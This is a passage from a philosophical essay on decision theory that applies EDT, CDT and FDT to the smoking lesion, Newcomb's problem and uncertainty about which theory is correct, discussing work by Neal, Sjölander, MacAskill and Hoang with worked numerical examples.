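The smoking lesion story leaves out how its characters make decisions. Suppose they all follow EDT, share the same beliefs and want the same things. EDT then recommends the same choice to all of them, so either everyone smokes or nobody does, and people with the lesion smoke as often as people without it. But EDT recommends against smoking only because smokers are more likely to have the lesion, and that correlation can't exist among these people. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* avoids this inconsistency by using robots that don't know their own preferences.

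The objection also applies to a single person in an ordinary population, if she knows she follows EDT. The reference article *Evidential Decision Theory* makes the point about a similar case, with a parasite instead of a lesion and petting cats instead of smoking. If EDT always recommended leaving cats alone, someone who knew she followed EDT would learn nothing about whether she had the parasite from leaving a cat alone.

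### A mixed population

An obvious reply is that most people follow no decision theory, and the lesion influences whether they smoke. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 people follow no theory, the other 200 follow EDT and abstain, and half of each group has the lesion. As before, smoking is worth +10, cancer is worth −100, and the risk of cancer is 50% with the lesion and 5% without it. Among the 800, 74% of those with the lesion smoke, as do 26% of those without it. Then 74% of all smokers have the lesion, compared with 34% of abstainers.

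An EDT follower who applies these figures to herself values smoking at −28.3 and abstaining at −20.3, so she abstains. But if she takes her own theory into account, she values abstaining at less than −20.3. All EDT followers abstain and half of them have the lesion, so her risk of cancer if she abstains is 27.5%.

Smoking is harder to value, because no EDT follower smokes and the probability of the lesion given smoking is again zero divided by zero. If she imagines smoking through a random slip, her chance of having the lesion stays at 50%. Smoking is then worth −17.5 and abstaining −27.5, so EDT recommends smoking. If every EDT follower reasons this way, they all smoke, and smoking still gives them no evidence of the lesion. Unlike the advice to abstain, the advice to smoke doesn't undermine itself. But if she thinks that an EDT follower who smoked would be as likely to have the lesion as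 any other smoker, smoking is worth −28.3, slightly less than abstaining, so she abstains.

So a mixed population makes the story consistent, but she still needs to know how likely the lesion would be if someone like her smoked.

Another way out is to drop the assumption that everyone has the same preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares do this when they apply FDT to the smoking lesion. Since the lesion affects whether people like smoking, they let the agent's act depend on one of two procedures, one for people born with the lesion and one for people born without it. She decides without knowing her own preferences. The two procedures can give different answers even though both follow FDT, so the correlation can remain. This version requires the agent to be ignorant in the same way as the robots, since if she knew what she liked, she would already have her evidence about the lesion.

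### Lesions that override the decision

A lesion might also make some people smoke regardless of what they decide. Suppose it does this to 5% of those who have it, and that everyone follows EDT and decides to abstain. Out of 1,000 people, 25 smoke, and all 25 have the lesion. Among the 975 who abstain, 48.7% have it. Smoking then has an expected utility of −40 and abstaining has one of −26.9, so EDT recommends abstaining. The correlation between smoking and the lesion, which this recommendation relies on, exists even though everyone follows EDT.

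However, nobody in this population has chosen to smoke. If the agent's options are decisions rather than acts, the lesion doesn't influence which one she takes, and deciding to smoke gives her no evidence about whether she has it. Deciding to smoke is worth −17.5, while deciding to abstain is worth −27.25 (she has a 2.5% chance of smoking anyway). EDT's advice therefore depends on whether she evaluates her decisions or her bodily acts, much as it did for van Fraassen's prisoners, whose slips were correlated.

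*Cheating Death in Damascus* raises the consistency objection against the Murder Lesion, in which a lesion makes people more likely to shoot and also makes them miss. Levinstein and Soares use a version from Joyce in which 20% of people have the lesion. Of these, 80% shoot and always miss, while 10% of the others shoot and always hit. A hit is worth +10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. They point out that FDT is a fixed function, so a lesion can't change its output for a given causal graph, set of probabilities and set of utilities. If the lesion does influence who shoots, something besides FDT must help determine the act, and the problem description leaves that out.

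They argue that the case is incomplete only for a follower of FDT. They think a follower of CDT could accept it as complete, because she may believe she can intervene directly on her acts. This looks too generous, since CDT also returns a fixed answer for fixed inputs. If a CDT follower knows that the lesion can't influence what CDT recommends, and that nothing will override her, then expecting to shoot is no evidence that she has the lesion. Her probability of having it stays at 20%, shooting stays worth +2, and the instability that made the case a problem for CDT disappears.

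To repair the case, Levinstein and Soares suppose that everyone is born with one of two programs. Both programs follow FDT some of the time. The rest of the time, one shoots and the other holds fire, whatever FDT recommends. The lesion makes the shooting program more likely. For example, suppose that each program follows FDT half the time, that 90% of people with the lesion have the shooting program, and that 90% of people without it have the other one.

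FDT makes a difference only in the half of cases where the program follows it. In those cases the chance of a lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth +2 on average and FDT recommends it. As a result, 95% of people with the lesion shoot and 55% of the others do. About 30% of shooters have the lesion, and the average shooter loses 2.1, while people who hold fire lose nothing. If EDT treats the shot itself as evidence, it recommends holding fire. Levinstein and Soares accept that shooters may do worse on average, but attribute this to factors that FDT doesn't control.

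Their repair can't reproduce the shooting rates in the original story, at least if everyone is built this way and FDT recommends shooting. To get rates of 80% and 10%, the programs would have to ignore FDT 110% of the time, which is impossible. Some people in the story must therefore decide in another way, so the population is mixed again.

### Lesions that act through the choice of theory

The lesion might instead influence which decision theory people adopt. If it made them more likely to follow CDT, people with the lesion would smoke more often even though everyone followed their theory perfectly and had the same beliefs and desires.

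Ahmed, quoted by Neal, calls this idea absurd, arguing that in any realistic case the lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of it. EDT and CDT give those people the same advice, so a lesion that changed only their decision theory couldn't make them smoke more. Neal agrees about the case Ahmed has in mind, but describes a world where everybody knows about the correlation. At first, smoking and cancer weren't correlated there, but people believed that they were and that smoking wasn't the cause. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer, and only some people smoked. Later research found that a correlation had arisen, and a randomized trial showed that smoking wasn't the cause. Interviews found no difference between smokers and abstainers in what they believed or wanted. The best remaining explanation is that something affects both which decision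 rule people follow and their risk of cancer.

Eells's metatickle argument excludes such a lesion by assuming that the agent is rational. Neal answers that the argument works only if nobody has made a mistake about decision theory. Whichever side is right about Newcomb's problem, many careful people have been wrong about it for decades. Neal's answer is a good one, and his story is no more far-fetched than the original.

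Neal thinks EDT seems to recommend abstaining in this world, because no informative feeling precedes the decision, but he leaves open whether someone could argue otherwise. An agent's knowledge of which decision theory she follows provides such an argument. Suppose 80% of people with the lesion follow CDT and 20% follow EDT, and the proportions are reversed for people without it. CDT followers smoke and EDT followers abstain.

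| What the agent knows about her theory | Cancer risk if she smokes | Cancer risk if she abstains | EDT value of smoking | EDT value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 14% | −31 | −14 |
| She follows EDT | 14% | 14% | −4 | −14 |

In the second row, the lesion affects smoking only through the choice of theory. An agent who knows that she follows EDT already has evidence that she probably lacks the lesion, and smoking wouldn't weaken it, so EDT recommends smoking. But if all EDT followers knew this much about themselves and reasoned this way, they would smoke as CDT followers do, and smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion. The correlation in Neal's world can last only if many people don't know which theory they follow, or don't use that knowledge.

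That is plausible for real people, who rarely think about decision theory before they smoke. Neal allows that they may use their rules unconsciously. He thinks an agent in this world should smoke in any case. He compares the situation to noticing that people who seem rational get cancer more often than people who don't. Hardly anyone would try to avoid cancer by doing things she thought irrational, and he wonders whether anyone could do so on purpose. A smoker with cancer can still say that she has the lesion through no fault of her own. But Neal concedes that she has less right to tell an abstainer that he could have done better, because most abstainers in this world lack what she sees as the clear-headedness that the lesion brings.

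A commenter on the post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* suggests that every version of the smoking lesion problem falls into one of two cases. If the lesion doesn't affect the agent's ability to reason, a reasoned decision to smoke isn't correlated with cancer, so she should smoke. If it does, she may be unable to carry out some strategies, and the question of what she should do is ill defined. The second claim seems too strong, because someone whose lesion makes her follow CDT can still ask what she should do, and can even change her mind about decision theory, although the lesion makes some answers more likely than others.

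### Sjölander's structural model

The statistician Arvid Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, turns this dispute into equations. In his kind of model, an equation determines each variable from its direct causes and an "error term", which covers every other influence on it. An agent is one particular set of values for all the error terms. To the lesion G, the act A, cancer Y and utility U, he adds D, the decision theory the agent follows, and M, the agent's subjective model of the world. The equation for the act is:

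A = f(D, M, G, error term)

A model that leaves out D and M can't distinguish a lesion that changes people's theories from one that makes them smoke directly. With D and M included, the two theories become rules for getting from M to A:

EDT: choose the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), according to M

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(U(a)), according to M

E is an average over the population, and U(a) is the utility someone would get if an outside intervention made them perform a. In the basic version, the lesion influences neither D nor M. D and M alone determine the act of anyone who follows EDT or CDT, so Sjölander concludes that the lesion can affect smoking only if some people follow neither theory. He notes that the lesion could instead influence D, as in Neal's story, or M.

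His Theorem 1 goes further and shows that if agents' subjective models are correct, every agent would perform the same act if she followed EDT. The same holds for CDT, though the act may be different. The proof is that a correct model gives the true population averages, which are the same for everybody, so the act with the highest average is also the same for everybody.

The theorem doesn't require people to have the same preferences, because in his definitions EDT and CDT maximise the population's average utility rather than the agent's own. Most decision theorists would not define them this way. In the formulas used since this discussion began, an agent uses her own utilities and everything she knows about herself, so two people with accurate but different information can rightly act differently. Theorem 1 proves the consistency objection for agents who treat themselves as random members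 of the population.

Sjölander suspects that some writers on CDT really have the individual's utility in mind, an idea he calls personal decision theory. Its followers choose whatever act would be best for them individually. If smoking makes 70% of people better off and the other 30% worse off by the same amount, a population of CDT followers will all smoke, while followers of personal decision theory will smoke only if it benefits them. He proves that no theory does better on average than personal decision theory, provided that agents' models are correct and the choice of theory affects their utility only through their acts. But a correct model for personal decision theory gives the agent's exact utility from each act, so she knows in advance whether she will get cancer. Personal decision theory does better than CDT partly because its followers know far more about themselves, and under the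 usual definition a CDT follower who knew as much would make the same choices.

### Newcomb's problem as a question of policy

Sjölander compares decision theories from the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could make everyone follow the same one, perhaps through education. He scores each theory by the average utility that people would then have. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses background facts such as the agent's age, sex and education, and may also detect signs of her decision theory, for instance in her eye movements or brain activity. The transparent box contains a sum x, and the opaque box may contain a prize z.

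CDT followers take both boxes. EDT followers take one, as long as the forecast is correlated strongly enough with people's choices. Let Δ be how much more likely a forecast of two-boxing would be if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. The difference between the average winnings is then:

average under CDT − average under EDT = x − zΔ

CDT therefore does better when Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 for the usual sums.

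| Δ | Which theory does better on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | CDT, by $1,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | Neither |
| 1 percentage point | EDT, by $9,000 |
| 100 percentage points | EDT, by $999,000 |

The predictor's accuracy doesn't determine Δ. A predictor that relied only on age and education might be right about most people now, because these correlate with how people decide. If a policy-maker converted everybody to EDT, that predictor would keep making the same forecasts, and many of the new one-boxers would find their box empty. But a predictor that detected which theory each person follows would adjust its forecasts.

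The score depends on several assumptions. The policy-maker must be able to change people's theories without changing the background facts, and the change must come before the prediction. Agents' models must be correct about the averages their theory uses. For EDT, those averages describe the population before the policy, when some people took one box and others took both. Once everyone follows EDT and takes one box, there are no two-boxers whose outcomes can be averaged. Sjölander also assumes that theories recommending the same act to everyone lead to the same forecasts.

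Even when all of this holds, the score shows which theory to promote, and a two-boxer can accept the result. If teaching people EDT would cause the predictor to fill more boxes, CDT itself recommends that the policy-maker teach it. An agent already in front of the boxes can't change their contents by adopting EDT, because any effect her theory had on them came when the predictor examined her.

### People in general or users of the same theory

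In all of these cases, an EDT follower has to choose a reference class, the group of people whose record she should use to estimate her own chances. She could use people in general, among whom smoking may be strong evidence of the lesion, or only people who share her decision theory, among whom it may be no evidence at all.

EDT seems to support using the narrower group. Its formula uses everything the agent knows, so if she knows that she follows EDT, an estimate that ignores this leaves out relevant evidence. But the narrower group may contain nobody who has performed one of the acts, and hardly anyone has kept records of what happens to people who follow EDT.

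If she ignored everyone outside that group, she would also lose evidence she needs. Even if everybody known to have fallen off a cliff while drunk was following no decision theory, an EDT follower shouldn't conclude that drinking near cliffs is safe for her. She has good reason to think alcohol affects her balance as it affects other people's, whatever theory she used in deciding to drink. She has much less reason to think a lesion is linked to her smoking as it is to theirs, if the link runs through cravings or habits that her theory would overrule. To tell the two cases apart, she has to know what produces each correlation. A defender of EDT can include this knowledge in the agent's probabilities, but a critic will say that it is causal knowledge and that CDT was right to require it.

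In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding worry is whether an agent should think the predictor is as accurate about her as about other people. Neal calculates how private information might change her answer. In one example, the predictor is 70% accurate overall and sorts people into two equally large categories. The agent also knows something about herself that the predictor ignores, such as whether she got a headache while thinking about the problem. This divides people into two further groups, and she has no idea in advance how often each group takes one box. If 80% of people are in her group, she should think the predictor is about 73% likely to be right about her. If 20% are, the figure falls to about 56%, because the predictor's record mostly reflects how well it does with the larger group.

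Even at 56% accuracy, EDT recommends taking one box, since the threshold is only 50.05%. But unlike knowing that she has a headache, knowing her decision theory may tell the agent what everyone in the group will do. If all EDT followers take one box, there is no record of any of them taking both, and EDT's advice again depends on whether the agent imagines taking both by a random slip or in a way that the predictor would have foreseen. What it would have foreseen depends on how it predicts.

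## When the agent is unsure which decision theory is right

Someone who has read both sides of the argument over Newcomb's problem may be unsure which decision theory is correct. She may also be unsure which theory she follows, so a story that calls its agent "unsure about decision theory" could mean either.

A philosopher might be certain that CDT is correct and have defended two-boxing in print for years, yet vote in large elections partly because she thinks people like her will vote if she does, which is an EDT follower's reason. She therefore can't say what she would do with a million dollars at stake. A trustee might be in the opposite position. She always chooses by CDT, as her contract requires, but thinks EDT may well be right.

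Doubt about which theory she follows should make an agent unsure what is in the opaque box, but doubt about which theory is correct should do so only if it affects how she chooses. Suppose a predictor can detect without error which theory people follow. If the philosopher is 70% sure that she follows CDT, she should be 30% sure that the box is full. The trustee knows that it is empty, and it would still be empty if she became 99% confident that EDT was correct but kept complying with her contract.

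### Weighing the theories

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, works out what follows if it should affect how she chooses. He motivates that view only briefly and concentrates on what it would mean for the dispute between EDT and CDT. On his proposal, the agent values each act by averaging the values that the theories give it, weighted by her credence (her degree of belief) in each theory. With c as her credence in EDT and the rest of her credence in CDT, an act is worth:

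M(A) = c × V(A) + (1 − c) × U(A)

In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, EDT favours taking one box by $799,000 and CDT favours taking both by $1,000. This rule therefore recommends taking one box when c × 799,000 is greater than (1 − c) × 1,000, that is, when c is above 0.125%. If dollars measure the stakes for both theories, someone who is 99.8% sure that CDT is right should still take one box.

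That threshold depends on what she knows about herself. Let g be the probability that the box is full if she one-boxes minus the probability that it is full if she two-boxes, given everything she knows. With the usual payoffs, the threshold is 0.001/g. If g is 80 percentage points, the threshold is 0.125%. If self-knowledge reduces g to 1 point, she needs a 10% credence in EDT, and at 0.2 points she needs 50%. At 0.1 points or below, EDT no longer favours one-boxing, so she has no reason to hedge.

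MacAskill motivates the rule with two cases in which changing the prizes seems to change the right answer. In the first, the transparent box holds a stick of gum and the opaque box may hold enough medicine to save a million lives. He thinks the agent clearly should take only the opaque box. In the second, the transparent box holds enough medicine to save a million lives, and the opaque box may hold the same amount plus a stick of gum. He thinks she clearly should take both boxes. With a perfect predictor, EDT recommends taking one box in both cases and CDT recommends taking two. But only EDT implies that much is at stake in the first case, and only CDT implies this in the second.

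He explains the disagreement between intuitions about the smoking lesion and the Psychopath Button in the same way. The numbers used earlier for those cases fit his explanation:

| Case | EDT's margin | CDT's margin | Credence in EDT needed to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 90% accurate predictor | One box, by $799,000 | Both, by $1,000 | 0.125% |
| Newcomb, perfect predictor, $20 and $10 | One box, by $10 | Both, by $10 | 50% |
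| Smoking lesion, craving unnoticed | Abstain, by 11.6 | Smoke, by 10 | 46% |
| Psychopath Button, Paul 5% sure he is a psychopath | Refrain, by 89 | Press, by 4.5 | 4.8% |

Someone with a 20% credence in EDT would smoke, leave the button alone and take one box in the standard Newcomb problem. These verdicts also depend on what the agent knows about herself. Once the smoker notices her craving, the theories agree about whether to smoke, so her credence in each no longer matters.

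The second row is MacAskill's own attempt at a fair test. He once considered himself a firm one-boxer, but he feels almost no inclination to take one box when the stakes are equal. He begins to feel it only when the opaque prize is about twenty times the sure one. On his rule, that would suggest a credence in EDT of about 5%, so the popularity of one-boxing in the standard case is weak evidence for EDT.

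MacAskill first outlined the proposal online, as wdmacaskill (2013), in *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*. In a comment there, Yudkowsky suggested that readers take both boxes in the second medicine case because they can't quite believe in a perfect predictor. His suggestion is supported by the fact that EDT recommends both boxes if the predictor is 99.9% accurate, since it then expects two-boxing to save about 2,000 more lives than one-boxing. MacAskill replied that his judgement would stay the same if ten thousand lives replaced the gum. That weakens Yudkowsky's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because even then EDT would recommend both boxes to anyone who thought the predictor was less than about 99.5% accurate.

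MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues report in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) that participants in their study were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT. This confirms that the amounts at stake affect people's choices, but not that people are hedging between theories.

A better argument for hedging is that it explains why it seems worth paying to find out which theory is correct. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a $5 book from the distant future that proves the answer. Under either theory alone, an agent should not buy it, because she would save money by simply acting on that theory. Yet refusing to pay seems reckless when the stakes are high. In the standard problem, an agent who hedges with even credences would take one box without the book, and there is a 50% chance that the book would show her she should take the extra $1,000, so it is worth $500 to her.

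In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick noticed that intuitions about Newcomb's problem depend on the stakes. But he thought causal and evidential decision theory were both legitimate, and that the weights he gave them measured their force, not anyone's uncertainty about which was right. His account therefore left no room for discovering that one of them was simply wrong.

### Comparing the stakes

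The 0.125% figure depends on utility being linear in money. MacAskill says he would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 1% chance of $1,000,000. For someone with those preferences facing a perfect predictor, EDT's margin is 99 times CDT's, so the threshold is 1%.

Even if the prizes were in units of utility, the rule would still need a common scale for EDT's and CDT's values, because it adds them together. People who are unsure about morality face a similar problem, since it is hard to say how many units of utilitarian benefit equal one broken promise. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is much easier for decision theories, because EDT and CDT both take the agent's utilities as given. They differ only in the probabilities they use, so they should share one utility function.

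This is a good argument that the theories agree about how much each outcome is worth. But hedging compares the gaps in value between acts, and each theory's gap measures something different. EDT's $799,000 is how much better the news would be if she took one box, while CDT's $1,000 is how much more she would get by taking both. A two-boxer could accept the shared utilities and still deny that the first figure represents a reason 799 times as strong as the second, even supposing EDT is true.

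MacAskill answers that the theories give identical values in ordinary choices, where an act is evidence only about things it influences, so those choices can fix the scale. This is the most natural convention, but the theories don't require it. If a unit of EDT's value counted for a hundredth as much, the threshold in the standard problem would be about 11%.

Another convention would rescale each theory's values so that its margin was the same in every two-option choice. The threshold would then always be 50%, and the agent would follow whichever theory she thought likelier. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers a related proposal for moral uncertainty, which gives the theories' values the same statistical spread, and rejects it because it makes the hedging rule insensitive to stakes. The same objection applies here, since an agent who ignored the stakes would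 treat the two medicine cases alike. The objection supports some sensitivity to stakes, but not the exact exchange rate behind the 0.125% figure.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues use hedging to argue that an altruistic agent should usually follow EDT even if she is nearly certain of CDT. In their example, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT favours taking only the opaque box by 8.8 expected lives, and CDT favours taking both boxes by one life. In this case, however, an agent with only 1% credence in EDT should take both, because 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1.

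But the universe is probably very large, and many other agents who reason much as she does may face similar choices. If she takes one box, that is evidence that they will too, and that they will save more people. An altruist cares about those people wherever they live, so EDT's margin grows with the number of such agents, while CDT's stays at one life because she can't influence anyone else's choice. If her taking one box raises the probability that each of them does by 1 percentage point, 1,025 of them are enough to make one-boxing the better hedge. To suggest how many there could be, the paper cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10^16 future human lives.

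That 1-point correlation has to hold given everything she knows about herself. If her beliefs, desires and decision rule screened off her act from the other agents' acts, the number of those agents wouldn't matter. But incomplete self-knowledge would hardly weaken the argument. If introspection reduced the correlation from 1 point to a thousandth of a point, about a million agents would be enough.

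One objection is that the shared utility scale biases the comparison towards EDT. MacAskill and colleagues reply with an example involving an evil twin. An agent faces a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box holds $10,000, the opaque box may hold $20,000, and she gives whatever she takes to charity. Her twin faces the same problem with half the money, always chooses as she does, and gives his money to a cause that undoes her work. Without him, EDT would favour one-boxing by $9,600, but his correlated choice reduces this to $4,800. CDT favours two-boxing by $10,000 with or without him. The stakes on the shared scale can therefore be higher for CDT, depending on whose choices are correlated with the agent's.

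This raises the worry that evil twins might cancel out all the helpful agents. The paper replies that an almost exact balance would be a striking coincidence. That reply is inadequate because EDT's margin depends on how many of each the agent expects, not on the actual numbers. If she thinks a surplus of evil twins is as likely as an equally large surplus of helpful agents, the expected effect is zero even though an exact tie is improbable.

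A better answer is that the agent knows of one agent who reasons as she does and shares her values, herself, which gives her some reason to expect more allies than opponents. The paper makes a similar argument about agents who tend to do the reverse of what she does. A slight imbalance is enough, since an expected surplus of one in a billion among 10^16 agents is still ten million agents.

The argument can work even when the agent has very little credence in EDT, which is also a reason to distrust it. For an infinite universe, MacAskill and colleagues compare acts by their expected value in ever larger regions around the agent, and any credence in EDT above zero is then enough for the argument to work. This method has the awkward result that moving people around, without changing anyone's welfare, can change which act is better. Baker calls a rule fanatical when tiny probabilities of enormous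 payoffs dominate its recommendations. The standard illustration is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for the agent's wallet and she hands it over because she can't be certain that he is lying.

Yudkowsky raised this worry in 2013. wdmacaskill replied that anyone who answers the mugger by limiting the stakes should apply the same limit when hedging between theories. Baker points out that the agent should also be unsure whether to impose the limit. If she hedges about that too, the stakes are higher under the rule without a limit, so that rule may determine her choice.

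### Uncertainty about how to hedge

An agent who hedges between EDT and CDT is using a further decision rule, which she may also doubt. Under one alternative, My Favourite Theory, she follows whichever decision theory she thinks is most likely to be right and ignores the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues accept that she should give this rule some credence. To weigh it against hedging she needs a third rule, which she may also doubt, and so on without end.

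The hedging rule comes in causal and evidential versions. MacAskill distinguishes them with the example of Sophie, who has 51% credence in EDT and 49% in CDT. Her opaque box may save two million lives, and her transparent box will save one million. She thinks that she is typical and that what typical people do is evidence about which theory is correct, so taking one box would raise her credence in EDT to 52%, and taking both would lower it to 40%.

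The causal version uses her present credences. Each theory favors its recommended act by about a million lives, so the causal version recommends one box by 51 to 49. The evidential version uses her credences conditional on each act. It values two-boxing at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 million lives and one-boxing at 2 million, so it recommends both boxes, although she should then expect to save only about a million people. MacAskill uses this against the argument that one-boxers end up richer, since the evidential version predictably does worse here. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes a series of choices in which EDT itself predictably does worse than CDT.

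Sophie's two kinds of uncertainty are linked, because she treats how people like her choose as evidence of how they should choose. Her credences also imply that she is already about 92% sure she will take one box, because 51% must be the average of 52% and 40%, weighted by how likely she thinks each act is.

The regress is sometimes harmless. Suppose an agent is unsure whether to use a hedging rule that gives EDT three-quarters of the weight or one that gives it a quarter, and is unsure between rules with the same two weightings at every higher level. The gap between the values the two rules give an act halves at each level, so the values converge. MacAskill adds that the agent can stop at any level where all the rules she finds credible recommend the same act. But he also constructs a case, using a risk-neutral rule and a risk-averse one, in which the recommendation alternates between two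 acts forever. He accepts that there may then be no fact about which act is most rational.

Hedging also changes what a predictor needs to know about an agent. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in EDT and takes one box in the standard Newcomb problem because she hedges. A predictor who knew only that she believed in CDT would leave the opaque box empty, and she would get nothing. A predictor who knew her credences and hedging rule would fill it. If she knows that the predictor considers only which theory people believe, she can infer that the box is empty whatever she does, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking the $1,000.

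If the predictor does look at her rule, and she knows that the rule's output is one-boxing, she can be nearly sure that the million is there. Her rule's recommendation then depends, as EDT's did earlier, on how she imagines taking both boxes. If she imagines doing so through a random slip, both theories favour two-boxing and so does her rule, contrary to the output she thought she knew. If she imagines doing so in a way the predictor would have foreseen, her rule still recommends one-boxing.

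## When the predictor knows more about the agent than the agent does

EDT recommends taking one box only if doing so would tell the agent something new about the prediction. If she can already work out the prediction from what she knows about herself, EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. EDT therefore supports one-boxing only if the predictor knows something about her that she doesn't, although with the usual prizes a little extra knowledge can be enough.

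### An agent in two parts

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) splits the agent into a system that forms beliefs, called Emma, and a system that makes the choice, called Dan. Emma follows the laws of probability, and her beliefs include probabilities for what Dan will do. She never gives any of his options a probability of zero, because even if she inspected him closely, he might change slightly before he chose. This also keeps every conditional probability defined. Emma can then work out which act has the highest expected reward given that Dan performs it. EDT recommends that act, but Dan may choose a different one.

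Hoang proves in Theorem 1 that for n options there is a problem in which Emma must be at least 1 − 1/n sure that Dan will choose badly by this standard. He imagines n closed boxes, of which Dan must pick one. A predictor has the same data as Emma and reasons as she does, so it knows how likely she thinks each choice is. Her probabilities add up to 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/n or less of being picked, and the predictor puts the prize in the first such box. If there are two boxes and Emma is 70% sure that Dan will pick the first, the prize is in the second, and she is 70% sure that he will miss it. With ten boxes, she must be at least 90% sure that he will miss it.

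Emma can work out where the prize is, but she can't expect Dan to act on that knowledge. If she did, she would be confident that he would pick that box, and the predictor would have put the prize somewhere else. So an agent facing this predictor can be at most 1/n confident that she will do what EDT recommends. Skyrms found a similar limit for CDT in problems with no ratifiable act. The theorem depends on the predictor using Emma's present probabilities. If the predictor had instead used her probabilities from yesterday, and she remembered them, Dan could collect the prize.

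### How much more the predictor must know

For Newcomb's problem, Hoang supposes that the predictor has all of Emma's data and more besides, and that it started from the same prior beliefs. It arrives at its own probability, ω, that Dan will take one box. It then tosses a biased coin that gives the opaque box a probability ω of being full. Emma doesn't know ω, but its average, by her lights, must equal p, her own probability that Dan will take one box. Let σ² be the variance of ω, which measures how widely she thinks it might range around p. Hoang derives:

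P(full | one box) = p + σ²/p

P(full | both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The first formula holds because Dan is more likely to take one box when ω is high. Learning that he took one box therefore makes high values of ω more probable, and so makes a full box more probable. The second holds for the opposite reason. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of σ²/(p(1 − p)), and Theorem 2 follows. If r is the sure sum and R the prize, EDT favours one box (or is indifferent) if and only if:

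r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p))

The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of Dan's choice as Emma sees it. The right-hand side is therefore the share of her uncertainty about Dan that she expects the predictor's extra data to remove. With the usual prizes, r/R is 0.001, so the predictor has to remove a thousandth of it. Suppose Emma is 50% sure that Dan will take one box, and thinks that the predictor's estimate is equally likely to be either of two figures:

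| Predictor's possible estimates | Share of Emma's uncertainty removed | EDT favours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% only (no extra data) | 0% | both boxes, by $1,000 |
| 49% or 51% | 0.04% | both boxes, by $600 |
| 48% or 52% | 0.16% | one box, by $600 |
| 40% or 60% | 4% | one box, by $39,000 |
| 10% or 90% | 64% | one box, by $639,000 |

In the first row, the predictor knows nothing that Emma doesn't, so σ² is zero and EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the prizes are. At the other extreme, a predictor with nearly complete data removes nearly all her uncertainty, and EDT recommends taking one box as long as the prize exceeds the sure sum by more than a small amount. Hoang also proves that giving the predictor more data never lowers σ².

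Jeffrey's urn, from which the agent and the predictor each draw a ticket, fits the formula. The predictor's draw is like the toss of a coin whose bias is the true proportion of tickets, which the agent doesn't know. If she thinks every proportion equally likely, σ² is 1/12 and p is 1/2, which gives the 33.3-point gap found earlier.

The formula also bears on whether deliberation can reconcile EDT and CDT. Skyrms assumed that the gap closes as the agent becomes nearly certain of her act, but this holds only if she becomes more confident by learning what the predictor already knows. If Emma is 99% sure that Dan will take one box, and thinks the predictor knows for certain what he will do, the gap is still 100 percentage points. This fits better with Huttegger's model, in which the gap closes as the agent learns about her own beliefs and desires. It also fits his admission that the model may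 fail when the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does.

Theorem 2 covers only predictors whose data include all of Emma's. If Emma has all of the predictor's data, she knows ω, and EDT recommends both boxes provided that the coin toss is independent of Dan's choice given what she knows. When each has data that the other lacks, which is the realistic case, Hoang expects the same pattern but does not prove it. He also does not address the uncertainty of an agent who has all the data but hasn't finished the calculation. The theorem applies only to EDT's recommendations, since under CDT two-boxing is $1,000 better for every value of σ².

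### When the predictor's record doesn't apply

An agent in Newcomb's problem usually hears about the predictor's record, not its data. Neal therefore separates two claims about accuracy. The first is that, to an outside observer, the predictor is right with probability R about people who take one box and also about people who take both. The second concerns a particular participant, with background information B:

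P(correct | one box & B) = P(correct | both boxes & B) = R

Neal requires both claims to hold. The first holds without the second for the philosophy student who could infer the forecast from the one question she was asked. The forecast is almost sure to be right if she takes both boxes and wrong if she takes only one.

Neal tries to repair the story by making her a new student who used to be a military intelligence officer and hasn't heard what her classmates think. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her choice is now evidence of how her classmates choose, and so of the forecast. But she may think her background makes her unusual. The predictor could be right about 99% of people without being any good at predicting former intelligence officers, so she would again have reason not to apply the 99% figure to herself.

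In his other example, participants choose at random. Half of them take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but can't foresee the outcome of anyone's randomising. It predicts one box for everyone in the first group and both boxes for everyone in the second, so its predictions are correct for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers.

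An observer who knows only this record would calculate that one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But a participant who has settled on taking one box with probability 0.8 knows which group she is in and can deduce that the opaque box is full, so for her one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. The forecast is certain to be right if she takes one box and certain to be wrong if she takes both. Her overall confidence in it is still 80%, because that is how likely she is to take one box. Neal considers accepting this weaker condition for people who randomise, but EDT's calculation needs the stronger condition that she has this confidence given each choice.

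Nozick avoided such cases by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds this unmotivated and compares it to penalising participants whose reasoning involves logarithms.

### What participants may know in a feasible case

Neal wants a Newcomb problem that someone could stage. His predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary facts such as education, height or brain volume, and estimates how often people in each category take one box. It gets its first estimates by deceiving an earlier group of participants about its accuracy, so the scheme needs money and is ethically questionable. It then makes its forecasts partly at random, so that it is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers.

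In one of his examples, people fall into two categories. The predictor always forecasts one box for people in the smaller category and forecasts one box 13.9% of the time for people in the larger one, which makes the predictor 77% accurate. The average winnings in the table follow from his figures.

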